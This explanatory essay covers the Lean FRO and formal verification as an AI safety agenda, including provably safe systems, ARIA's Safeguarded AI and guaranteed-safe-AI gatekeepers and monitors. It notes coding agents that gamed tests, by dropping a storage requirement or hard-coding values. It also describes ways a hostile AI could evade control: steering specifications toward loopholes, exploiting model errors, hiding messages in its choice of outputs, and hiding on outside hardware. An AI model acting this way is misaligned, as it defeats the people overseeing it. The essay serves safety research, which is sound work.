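# The Lean FRO and provable safety: formal verification as an AI safety agenda

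## What is the Lean FRO, and why is it cited in arguments about AI safety?

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. A non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), develops it. Mathematicians use Lean to verify their theorems, and companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use it to prove that pieces of software do what they should.

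Lean also comes up in arguments about AI safety. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro proposed building powerful AI systems that provably satisfy requirements specified by humans. The British research agency ARIA set out a related plan in its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, and the non-profit Atlas Computing takes a similar approach. These proposals rely heavily on the observation that checking a proof is much easier than finding it, so the person checking it doesn't need to trust its author, even when the author is an AI.

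### Proofs that a machine checks

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the model covers. The formal statement of that requirement is called the specification. For payment software, the specification might be that no transfer creates or destroys money.

Lean is a proof assistant, which is software that people use to write specifications and proofs and that checks each step mechanically. Other proof assistants include Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls a proof formal once it has been checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory people could do this by hand, but in practice the number of steps requires a computer.

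Most of Lean exists to help users find proofs. Users give it commands called tactics, some of which run long automatic searches. A tactic must end by producing a complete proof in a small core language, and that proof goes to a separate component, the kernel, which does nothing but check proofs. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* explains that a bug in a tactic therefore cannot make Lean accept a false theorem. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a suitable kernel would be a few thousand lines of code, small enough for a person to audit completely.

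For example, the function `clamp` below limits a number `x` to the range from `lo` to `hi`, as a thermostat might limit a requested temperature.

```lean
def clamp (lo hi x : Int) : Int :=
  if x < lo then lo
  else if hi < x then hi
  else x

theorem clamp_in_range (lo hi x : Int) (h : lo ≤ hi) :
    lo ≤ clamp lo hi x ∧ clamp lo hi x ≤ hi := by
  grind [clamp]
```

The first block is an ordinary program. The second begins with the specification that, for all whole numbers `lo`, `hi` and `x`, if `lo` is no greater than `hi`, then the result lies between them. The proof is the single instruction `grind [clamp]`. It runs `grind`, a tactic that the Lean FRO promotes for case analysis and inequalities, which unfolds the definition of `clamp` and searches for a proof.

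The argument it has to find has three cases. If `x` is below `lo`, the result is `lo`, which is at least `lo` and, by the assumption `h`, at most `hi`. If `x` is above `hi`, the result is `hi`, which is at most `hi` and, by `h`, at least `lo`. Otherwise the result is `x`, which is already in the range. Rather than trying sample inputs, the kernel checks a fully spelled-out version of this argument, confirming that the cases cover every possibility and that every inequality follows by a permitted rule.

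A tester would try only some of the possible inputs. If the three numbers were ordinary 64-bit integers, there would be 2¹⁹² combinations, about 6 × 10⁵⁷, and no test suite could cover a noticeable fraction of them. That may not matter for honest mistakes in so short a function, but it matters more if the programmer is hostile. Suppose someone adds a line that returns `hi + 1` when `x` equals one particular secret number. A million random tests would have about one chance in 18 trillion of hitting it, whereas the proof would fail at once because the theorem would be false. Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded a verification company, said in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that testing tools find a great many problems but never show that you have found the last one.

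The theorem about `clamp` is weaker than it looks, because a function that ignored `x` and always returned `lo` would also satisfy it. To rule that out, the specification would also have to require that a number already in the range comes back unchanged. Even then, the function could return `lo` for numbers above the range. The kernel can't detect these gaps, because it checks the proof against the statement and has no access to what the writer intended. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The result passed its tests, and it would also have passed a proof if the specification hadn't required storage.

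Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives an example of such a slip. Its two-line Lean statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed. But Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers, so setting a, b and c to 0 makes the statement false, and it cannot be proved.

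A guarantee's trusted base is everything it depends on that nobody has proved. For `clamp`, that includes the specification and the kernel, which can have bugs (developers found a serious one in 2026). Running the program adds to the trusted base. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, points out that applying a proof to the compiled program's behaviour requires trusting the compiler too. Anyone relying on the program must also trust the machine it runs on.

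### The organisation

A focused research organisation is roughly a non-profit start-up for science. Its full-time team builds one piece of shared infrastructure, usually one that needs more engineering than a university group can manage and that no company would fund for profit. Convergent Research, founded in 2021, sets up such organisations in many fields and has raised almost $400 million, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*.

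De Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. In July 2023, he and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO under Convergent Research, whose *Lean FRO* describes a five-year mission, which would run to mid-2028. The Lean FRO says it aims to make formal verification more accessible in mathematics, software and hardware, and theorem proving with AI. In practice, that means making Lean handle larger projects, improving its documentation and automation, and finding a way for it to support itself in the long run. The team had 20 people in February 2026.

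De Moura is its chief architect and also works in the Automated Reasoning Group at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Sources give different titles for the AWS job. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* described de Moura as a senior principal applied scientist, as did the FRO's website in September. In October, Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, introduced de Moura as a vice-president and distinguished scientist. De Moura did not correct this, so a promotion in the autumn seems the most likely explanation.

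The FRO's funders include the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Richard Merkin Foundation, Simons Foundation International and Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets. In July 2025 Gerko gave $5 million to the FRO and $5 million to Mathlib, the Lean community's library of formal mathematics. The AI company Harmonic added $300,000 in February 2026. In July 2026 Amazon announced the largest single donation in the FRO's history. It did not publish the sum, which is presumably more than Gerko's $5 million.

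### De Moura's case for proof

De Moura's own argument is about software, which AI now writes much faster than people can review. The February essay cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler could boot Linux, but nobody had proved it correct, and according to de Moura it hard-coded some values to satisfy the test suite. Human review was never that strong a defence. Reviewers missed Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used security library OpenSSL, for two years.

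The essay also considers deliberate sabotage. Someone who poisons an AI's training data could plant subtle weaknesses in everything the AI writes, and could study the tests to evade them. De Moura's example is a cryptographic library whose running time varies slightly with the secret key. Its outputs are all correct, so ordinary tests pass, but an attacker who measures the running time can learn the key. Requiring a proof that the running time does not depend on the key would expose the flaw, if the specification includes this property and the formal model covers timing.

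These arguments for verification aren't new, but de Moura thinks verification has become cheaper. Writing proofs by hand cost too much for most software, and AI can now do much of that work. At the FRO, Kim Morrison had Claude, a general-purpose AI, rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean with minimal guidance. Claude then proved that compressing any data under one gibibyte and decompressing it again returns exactly the original, at every compression level. Coding agents later made the program faster, and had to restore the proof whenever a change broke it. Lorica reports that in one benchmark the resulting program compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust version.

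This is a real theorem about a useful program, but it has the same weakness as the one about `clamp`. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The evidence that the Lean version follows the zlib format comes from the original library's tests, which it passed. So de Moura's claim that nobody can game a proof holds only for the property somebody wrote down.

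The essay mostly accepts this. It predicts that writing specifications will become the core of engineering, and suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct, then having the AI write a fast one and prove that the two always give the same results. It also raises the question of who decides what "correct" means for a voting system or an AI safety monitor, and concedes that a formal specification only makes that question explicit without answering it.

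### Why safety researchers cite Lean

De Moura worries mainly about bad code, while Omohundro worries about AI systems that attack the infrastructure people depend on. In comments on the forum LessWrong from around August 2024, Omohundro wrote that the only practical way to be sure of that infrastructure is "to model our systems formally using tools like Lean", and to choose designs that a given class of adversary provably cannot break.

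The kernel is the reason for wanting a proof assistant in particular. As *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, a tactic of any complexity can produce a proof without adding anything to what the user must trust. This applies to an AI that writes proofs as much as to `grind`. The kernel checks the proof in the same way whether the AI is brilliant, badly confused or trying to deceive. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk from November 2025, Tegmark describes the division of labour this allows, under the name vericoding: a person writes the specification, an AI writes both the program and the proof, and the person runs a small checker. Omohundro would make the proof a condition for acting, saying that an AI that cannot supply it "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

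Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. But checking can still require a lot of computing power. When Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory trying to compile them, and Anthropic had to lend Buzzard a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

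I think the larger cost lies in reading the statement.

Xena gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem that the AI company Axiom has proved in Lean. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. A safety specification for a complicated system could easily be as long, and an error in it would matter more.

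Lean appeals to these writers for two more reasons. First, it handles both mathematics and programs, so a model of a physical device, the software that controls it and the proof about the two together can all be written in one language. Second, AI systems have plenty of Lean to learn from. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, and Omohundro noted in 2024 that many AI provers were training on it. Omohundro also reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. That forecast turned out to be about right or too cautious, since in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a form of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, together with a Lean proof.

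### Citing Lean and citing the Lean FRO

Omohundro calls Lean one of several powerful proof assistants, along with Coq, Isabelle, MetaMath and HOL Light. The safety argument would still hold with any of them, though switching would mean giving up some libraries and trained AI provers. De Moura likewise writes that if something better than Lean comes along, the mission will still have succeeded.

The Lean FRO has not adopted the safety agenda as its own, and neither it nor Convergent mentions AI safety when describing the FRO's mission. The closest the FRO comes is a line in its manual that lists "unaligned AI" among the high-risk situations that call for Lean's strictest form of proof checking. Gerko's gift was for mathematical research, and Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* refers to accurate and reliable AI. There is no evidence that the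 Sloan, Merkin or Simons foundations gave AI safety as a reason for their support.

Amazon is the exception, naming "agentic safety" in its announcement as the most exciting use of Lean. Its example is a product that keeps customers' AI agents within set boundaries, with Lean used to prove the policy language correct. This aim is narrower than Tegmark and Omohundro's, which is to keep control of AI more capable than people. Money for Lean may still help with the larger aim, since better automation and more reliable checkers are useful to everyone, but somebody has to apply them to the problem. The newsletter *July October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that venture capital flowing into formal methods, especially Lean, "doesn't turn into AI security gains by default".

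The FRO itself matters to the safety argument because of its independence. De Moura argues that one vendor should not supply both the AI and the checker, because that creates a conflict of interest. Amazon gives a similar reason for funding Lean outside the company, saying that customers, auditors and regulators can inspect the tools themselves. Yet Amazon sells AI agents, employs Lean's chief architect and has made the FRO's largest donation. The protection against that conflict is mostly technical, since Lean's code is open and users can export a proof and run it through a checker that someone else wrote. In the October interview with Lorica, de Moura said that two such checkers had themselves been verified and that a third was on the way.

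## How could a mathematical proof control an AI more capable than people?

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their 2023 paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. They assume the worst case, in which the AI or the person controlling it is hostile, and the AI hacks and manipulates at least as well as the best human experts. Their defence relies on the fact that even such an AI cannot prove a false theorem.

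### From a trained network to checked code

In their plan, AI systems first discover algorithms and knowledge that people lack. AI then rewrites these discoveries as proof-carrying code, meaning programs that come with a machine-checkable proof that they meet a specification. Finally, a global industry standard ensures that powerful computers run only programs whose proofs pass the check.

George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in the 1990s. A computer that received a program from a stranger could check the proof that came with it instead of trusting the stranger. The proofs were originally meant for modest properties such as type safety, which prevents errors like treating text as a number. Tegmark and Omohundro think the idea can now apply much more widely, because machine learning can find proofs too complex for people to write.

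People keep control of the specification and the proof checker. The checker can be tiny. MetaMath, a deliberately simple proof system, has one that takes about 300 lines of Python. AI would help people notice properties missing from the specification, but a hostile AI could use that role to steer them towards a specification with a loophole.

The plan also needs provably compliant hardware, meaning devices that act only when they meet a formal specification. The rules for such a device form a provable contract, which extends the idea of a smart contract to physical actions. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out a transaction only if coded conditions hold. Under a provable contract, secure hardware checks for what the contract requires, such as a regulator's cryptographic signature or a proof attached to a program, before a drone takes off or a factory machine starts.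 Meta-contracts restrict how people can change the contracts, for example by fixing a voting procedure.

Some of the suggested contracts require no understanding of the AI. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, could stop working unless it received a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. A regulator could then shut an AI down by withholding the tokens. Other contracts would make a program expire on a set date or run only in a permitted place. To stop people from opening the device and bypassing the contract, sensors would detect tampering and trigger deletion of the device's keys.

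A rule that computers run only proven code conflicts with the plan's reliance on neural networks to make the discoveries, because training a network means running it before anyone can prove much about it. The rule would probably need an exception for sealed training facilities, with proofs that nothing gets out of them.

### Stopping a bioterrorist attack

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the plan with a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. In it, a terrorist group uses AGI to design a lethal virus and the steps for making it. It hires a laboratory to synthesise the DNA, releases the virus over a city from AI-controlled drones and spreads its message with social media bots.

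Under the plan, the attackers would need a proof at every stage. The design AI would release only designs that are provably safe for humans. If the attackers tried a different AI, data-centre GPUs would not run it without a safety certificate, and chip factories would not sell GPUs that lacked this check. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety before operating, and the bots would need proof that they were human.

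The attackers must get through all of these stages, so one reliable barrier could stop them. But some barriers are much harder to build than others. Checking that a program carries a valid certificate is ordinary computer science. Proving that a molecule is safe for humans would require a formal account of how molecules harm people, which nobody has.

The paper's priorities are more practical than this example. It puts nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, followed by the GPUs that run AGI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. It also notes that a useful specification can be as simple as requiring valid credentials to log in to a computer.

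### Why AI might find the proofs

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to handle this partly by splitting proofs into pieces. For example, a blind search for a proof of 40 symbols, each with two options, has 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about 1.1 trillion. Given a statement that the proof reaches halfway, the prover can search separately for a 20-symbol proof of that statement and a 20-symbol proof from there to the end. The two searches have 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ candidates, or about 2.1 million.

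The saving depends on guessing the halfway statement. Even if the prover tried a thousand wrong ones first and searched each completely, it would examine about 2 billion candidates, roughly 500 times fewer than the blind search. Programs often come with good halfway statements because programmers divide their code into functions and have a reason to think each function works.

The evidence for this optimism in 2023 was that AI could prove 82.6% of MetaMath theorems in 2022, up from 56.5% in 2020. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI's success rate at proving that existing programs meet their specifications had risen from 68% in 2024 to 96% in 2025, so the expectation of rapid progress was right. The rest of the plan depends on whether people can state the right theorems about real systems.

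### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that their approach is the only one that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which is distinct from his better-known incompleteness theorem. It implies that if a statement can't be proved from a set of axioms, then some possible world fits the axioms but violates the statement. Tegmark and Omohundro infer that, because computers have a finite number of states, a safety property with no proof can be violated, and that a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find out how.

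This works for a finite system that the axioms describe completely. For example, the airlock of a biohazard laboratory has an inner and an outer door, and its controller opens either door only if the other is closed. Starting with both closed, the airlock can reach only three of its four states: both closed, inner open, and outer open. Listing them proves that the doors are never open together. If the programmer forgot the check on the outer door, there would be no proof, and opening the inner door and then the outer one would break the rule.

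The argument has several gaps when applied to real machines. One is that a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it. One kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, about 10²⁴⁶⁶, which is too many to list. Many programs have short proofs, like the three-case proof about `clamp`, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a short one. So if a search for a proof fails, the system may be unsafe, or the proof may just be hard to find.

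The model may also omit something. If both doors spring open during a power cut and the model doesn't include power cuts, the proof is valid but the laboratory is still unsafe. The paper cites a chip with a hidden capacitor that opens a back door once a rare instruction has charged it enough. A proof about the chip's digital logic would not cover this. An omission can also make it impossible to prove that a safe airlock is safe, for example if the axioms don't rule out doors that open by themselves.

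The theorem also doesn't show that an attacker will find a flaw. Someone could in principle guess any 256-bit cryptographic key, but each guess has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of being right. Provable contracts rely on cryptographic signatures, which are likewise secure only in practice, and most signature schemes also assume without proof that some mathematical problem is hard.

The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that anyone who wants certainty needs a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro add that a capable adversary can fake other kinds of evidence, for instance by behaving well in tests. This is a good reason to prefer proofs where people can get them, but it doesn't show that every approach without proofs will fail.

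### Getting code out of neural networks

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. They acknowledge that this is controversial, but argue that networks are special because of how they learn. A small change to a network's numerical weights changes its error smoothly, so training can improve it step by step, whereas a search through all possible Python programs can't be guided this way. Once training has found a good algorithm, they say, conventional code could run it just as efficiently.

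This assumes that the network has learned something that fits into reasonably compact code, since code that reproduced millions of weights would be no easier to verify than the network. The assumption is plausible for steering a rocket, but less clearly so for recognising a dog in a photograph, where nobody has written down a compact rule that works well.

The paper proposes two ways of getting the code. A language model could write it directly, as a physicist can write down the law of gravity without knowing how their own brain works. The authors worry that an AI may need to be an AGI before it can do this for everything it knows, which could be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could inspect the first one's weights and work out the algorithm. This is an ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Most interpretability research would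 be useful even if it explained only part of a network, but this approach would have to produce a working replacement for the network.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectured that the share of its knowledge that a network can export as code grows with its intelligence. Cats can't code, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know, so a superintelligence might manage much more. The analogy is suggestive but thin evidence about networks. Even if the conjecture is true, the amount of knowledge a network can't export could keep growing. A network that exports 10% of 100 units leaves 90 behind, and one that exports 50% of 1,000 leaves 500. Developers would then be tempted to deploy the more capable network instead of the safer code.

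Verifying the network itself would be simpler. Researchers have made progress on this, mostly for small networks and narrow properties. A typical task is to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. Verifiers do this by working out the range of values that each layer can produce.

The ranges are hard to keep tight. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One unit computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes x₁ − x₂, so both lie between −2 and 2. Their sum is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. But a verifier that tracks only the ranges doesn't account for the units' shared inputs, so it calculates a range of −4 to 4 for the sum. Over many layers, such errors can make the result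 useless.

More precise methods split the problem into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. For networks built from ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron, this kind of verification is NP-complete. One bad input is enough to prove a violation, but nobody knows a general method that always gives short proofs that there are no violations, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists. Proofs may therefore not be quick to check, because a checker that is fast on each line still takes a long time on an enormous proof.

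Memory is also a limit, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of splitting the work across two GPUs. One halved peak memory but made the bounds much looser on deeper networks. The other reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds.

Neural network verification "remains an open problem", according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its tests concerned changes to a single pixel. The benchmark for vision transformers, which share the basic architecture of language models, used networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which its designers had deliberately made shallow and narrow. For these networks, the verification tools checked whether changing each pixel by at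 most 1/255 of its range could change the label, not whether the label was right.

Language models are even harder to verify because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens, too many to check. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) instead approximates a transformer with a simpler mathematical machine that existing tools can analyse. Its construction covers a transformer with one layer, and its test of whether two models behave alike is statistical.

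People often verify a neural network outside the software that defines and runs it, so the theorem may not apply to the program that runs. *TorchLean* (2026) lets them define, run and verify networks within Lean. This makes it clearer what a theorem is about, but it is still hard to prove things about large networks.

Work on turning networks into code is closer to what Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on tasks such as sorting numbers and copying text, then translated the networks into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. Under a simplifying assumption about one component, an exact translation always exists, but it can be huge. The translation of a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character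 in a string was 16,201,616 lines long, and the researchers reduced it to three lines by removing the parts that made little difference.

The method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network could handle longer inputs than it had seen in training, and for 9 of 14 formal languages. It failed for the networks that could not handle longer inputs. Success meant the program matched the network on at least 90% of sampled inputs. That rate would be far too low to certify the network, but the plan is to run the program instead, and a proof about the program would hold however badly it imitated the network. Mismatches would make the program less capable, while its safety would depend on the specification.

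*Weights to Code* (2026) instead extracts readable programs from a transformer built for that purpose. Neither method comes close to converting a general-purpose AI into a program. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be converted into a simple RASP program, although it might contain smaller ones. For now, having AI write verified code looks much more promising than extracting it from the weights.

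### Can proofs reach the physical world?

In 2024, Andrew Dickson published a critique on LessWrong that focused on the gap between formal models and the world. Dickson's example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in its landing software. But nobody had proved that the rover would land safely, and according to one analysis Dickson cited, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

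Dickson argued that biology and society have no complete set of rules from which to prove anything. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body. A leading achievement in 2022 was simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to model, since a chatbot's answer could reach anyone and a genuine photograph can mislead people when it is shown out of context.

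Even with perfect rules, the prover would need data on the starting conditions. Dickson pointed to a project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

Omohundro replied in the comments that physics already has a complete theory of everyday conditions, citing an argument by the physicist Sean Carroll. This helps against an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him as saying that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. The reply helps less against Dickson's objection, because knowing the laws that govern atoms doesn't let anyone calculate what a virus will do to a person.

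Omohundro also noted that proofs don't always require simulation. For example, conservation of energy limits how far a frictionless spring can stretch, however long it oscillates. But nobody knows a comparably simple law for the immune system.

The better reply was that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to prove things about whatever already exists. For DNA, Omohundro suggested that a synthesiser should make only sequences that an authority has signed as safe. The proof would then cover the machine's signature check and its resistance to tampering, and wouldn't require a model or measurements of the human body. This largely avoids the problems Dickson raised about biology and data, but the guarantee is weaker because the authority could still approve a harmful sequence by mistake.

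Dickson raised another difficulty that this change does not resolve. Someone has to establish that the physical machine matches the one the proof describes, with no manufacturing defect or hidden back door, and this could require intrusive inspections. Omohundro would rely on tamper sensors and trustworthy records of each component's history. Tegmark and Omohundro write that researchers still have to develop a formal framework for such hardware and prove that it would detect physical attacks.

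Omohundro offered bridges as evidence that formal rules can work in the physical world. Engineers have design rules that usually produce safe bridges, and Lean could check that a design follows them. Another commenter replied that the rules assume a well-meaning designer, so someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and still succeed. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. Lean can confirm that a hostile AI has followed the rules, but people would need much better rules before that check could protect them.

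*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) uses information theory to argue more generally that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept, such as harm, must be incomplete. If so, better biology alone would not fix the problem. Young also proves that even a simplified form of checking what one's own software means is NP-complete. This threatens the plan less, since the AI can choose to write programs that are easy to verify. Young instead proposes enforcing physical limits that hold whatever the software does, similar to a GPU that stops when its tokens run out.

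Another commenter gave an example involving only software. A program can come with a proof that it never overflows its memory or runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It could still send a series of ordinary-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in an old database on someone else's server. To rule this out, the specification would have to cover every system the program might affect, including bugs nobody has discovered.

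Omohundro's general answer to such threats was to protect the infrastructure first. The server's owner can prove that no sequence of requests will make the server break its rules, which is much easier than proving that a program will never harm anything. But this only protects servers whose owners have replaced the old software, and Omohundro expected that massive change to happen only after large-scale AI attacks had begun. An AI could also hide on hardware outside the system, a problem Omohundro called potentially huge. He said the designs that would guarantee safety require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure.

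## What have ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and Atlas Computing done with the idea?

In 2024, Tegmark and Omohundro set out a broader version of the plan with 15 other researchers, including David Dalrymple (known as davidad), who was then running ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. These approaches don't require anyone to turn a neural network into readable code. People don't need to understand how the AI works if they can verify that its outputs are safe.

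### Balancing a power grid

Supply on an electricity grid has to match demand at every moment, or the grid's frequency drifts and equipment starts to disconnect. Suppose an AI proposes a new schedule for the power stations and batteries every five minutes. A checking system called a gatekeeper lets each schedule take effect only if it comes with an adequate safety guarantee. The guarantee requires a world model, a specification and a verifier.

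The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. For the grid, it would include how fast each power station can change its output, how much charge the batteries hold and how the frequency responds to a shortfall. It would also have to cover weather, breakdowns and the electricity use of millions of people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest allowing for a range of behaviour instead of predicting it. For example, engineers might assume only that demand over the next five minutes will be between 30 and 32 gigawatts. The schedule then has to be safe for every value in that range.

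The specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, such as the grid frequency staying between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. Some blackouts will happen whatever the AI does, so the specification could instead limit how much the AI adds to the risk compared with doing nothing. Nora Ammann suggests limits of this kind in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 version of ARIA's programme thesis. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the AI to be able to satisfy the specification completely. An AI told to make blackouts as rare as possible could always take more control to reduce the risk a little further, whereas one told to keep the risk below a limit can stop once the risk is below it.

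The verifier produces a certificate that the schedule meets the specification, according to the world model. In the simplest case, the certificate is a proof that nothing can go wrong. No such proof exists for a realistic grid, because enough power stations could fail at once to cause a blackout under any schedule. The verifier can still prove an upper bound on the probability of a blackout.

One method uses a score called a supermartingale. An AI trains a neural network to give every state of the grid a score of zero or more, with every blackout state scoring at least 1. The verifier then proves that, from every state, the expected score at the next step is no higher than the current score. If the grid starts with a score of 0.001, the chance that it ever reaches a blackout is at most 0.1%. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with £1, cannot borrow and plays only fair or unfavourable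 games has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching £1,000. A good score is hard to find, but checking one takes much less computation. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a team at the University of Birmingham that works on these certificates.

The world model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the chance of this is at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe under the model will stay safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A year contains 105,120 five-minute steps, so if ε is one in a million, the grid stays safe for the year with a probability of at least 90%. If ε is one in 100,000, the guaranteed probability falls to 35%. The true figures would probably be better, since a modelling error doesn't always cause a blackout, but the model still has to be very reliable.

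### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this approach only shifts the problem to showing that the world model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

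For example, suppose two power stations each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the model treats the failures as independent, the chance of both failing that day is one in 100 million. But if the stations share a gas pipeline, the true chance could be close to one in 10,000. The proof would be valid, but the probability it relied on would be too low by a factor of nearly 10,000.

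Ammann, a co-author of the paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model can be vague as long as it is correct. Researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation. Engineers who are unsure about demand can widen the range from 30–32 gigawatts to 29–34. The AI must then keep more power in reserve, which costs money, but the guarantee still holds if the forecasting error is larger. Engineers can also require the schedule to work even if both power stations fail, without estimating how often that happens.

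Ammann would add a runtime monitor, which compares the model's predictions with events on the grid and switches to a simpler backup controller if the two diverge. In one such design, the verifier has to prove only that the backup could still rescue the grid after the AI's next step or two. This is much easier than proving the AI's own plan safe for a year.

I think this is a good answer for systems that engineers understand well, such as grids. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. Even on a grid, widening a range helps only if the model includes the right quantity. If nobody thought to include the shared pipeline, extra margin on demand might not be enough. A monitor would detect the power stations failing, but perhaps too late for the backup controller to do anything.

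Ammann's proposal for biology has a similar gap. Ammann would check whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a human body, which Dickson thought necessary. That test alone would also flag useful sequences, such as some gene therapies. Ammann would therefore collect antibodies that neutralise the flagged proteins, and refuse to synthesise a sequence only if no such antibody is possible. This is much more manageable than simulating a body, though Ammann says it is still too hard for current technology. But some bacteria release lethal toxins without entering human cells, so a rule about cell entry would not be enough to make DNA synthesis safe.

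A hostile AI makes modelling errors more dangerous. Suppose one in 10,000 of the schedules that pass the check would cause a blackout. An AI that chose among them at random would rarely pick a bad one, but a hostile AI that understood the grid better than the engineers could pick one every time. The formula above doesn't cover this, because it assumes ε stays small whatever the AI chooses.

An AI could hide messages in its choices, since picking one of 1,024 acceptable schedules can convey 10 bits of information. To prevent this, Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only one that meets the requirements. For example, the requirements could specify the cheapest safe schedule. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which would also stop it from searching for a schedule that exploits an error in the model. Proving that a schedule is the cheapest is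 harder than proving it is safe, so Ammann would sometimes settle for limiting how much choice the AI has.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. That is probably true, but the accurate model might exist only in the AI's weights, where nobody can audit it. They add that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This second argument is a better reply to Hatfield-Dodds, because other experts can inspect a written model and reuse it for the next AI. They would still have to find what the model omits, which is much the same work as threat modelling.

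### ARIA's original plan

ARIA gave Safeguarded AI £59 million to develop these ideas between mid-2024 and the end of 2027. The original plan combined tooling, machine learning and applications.

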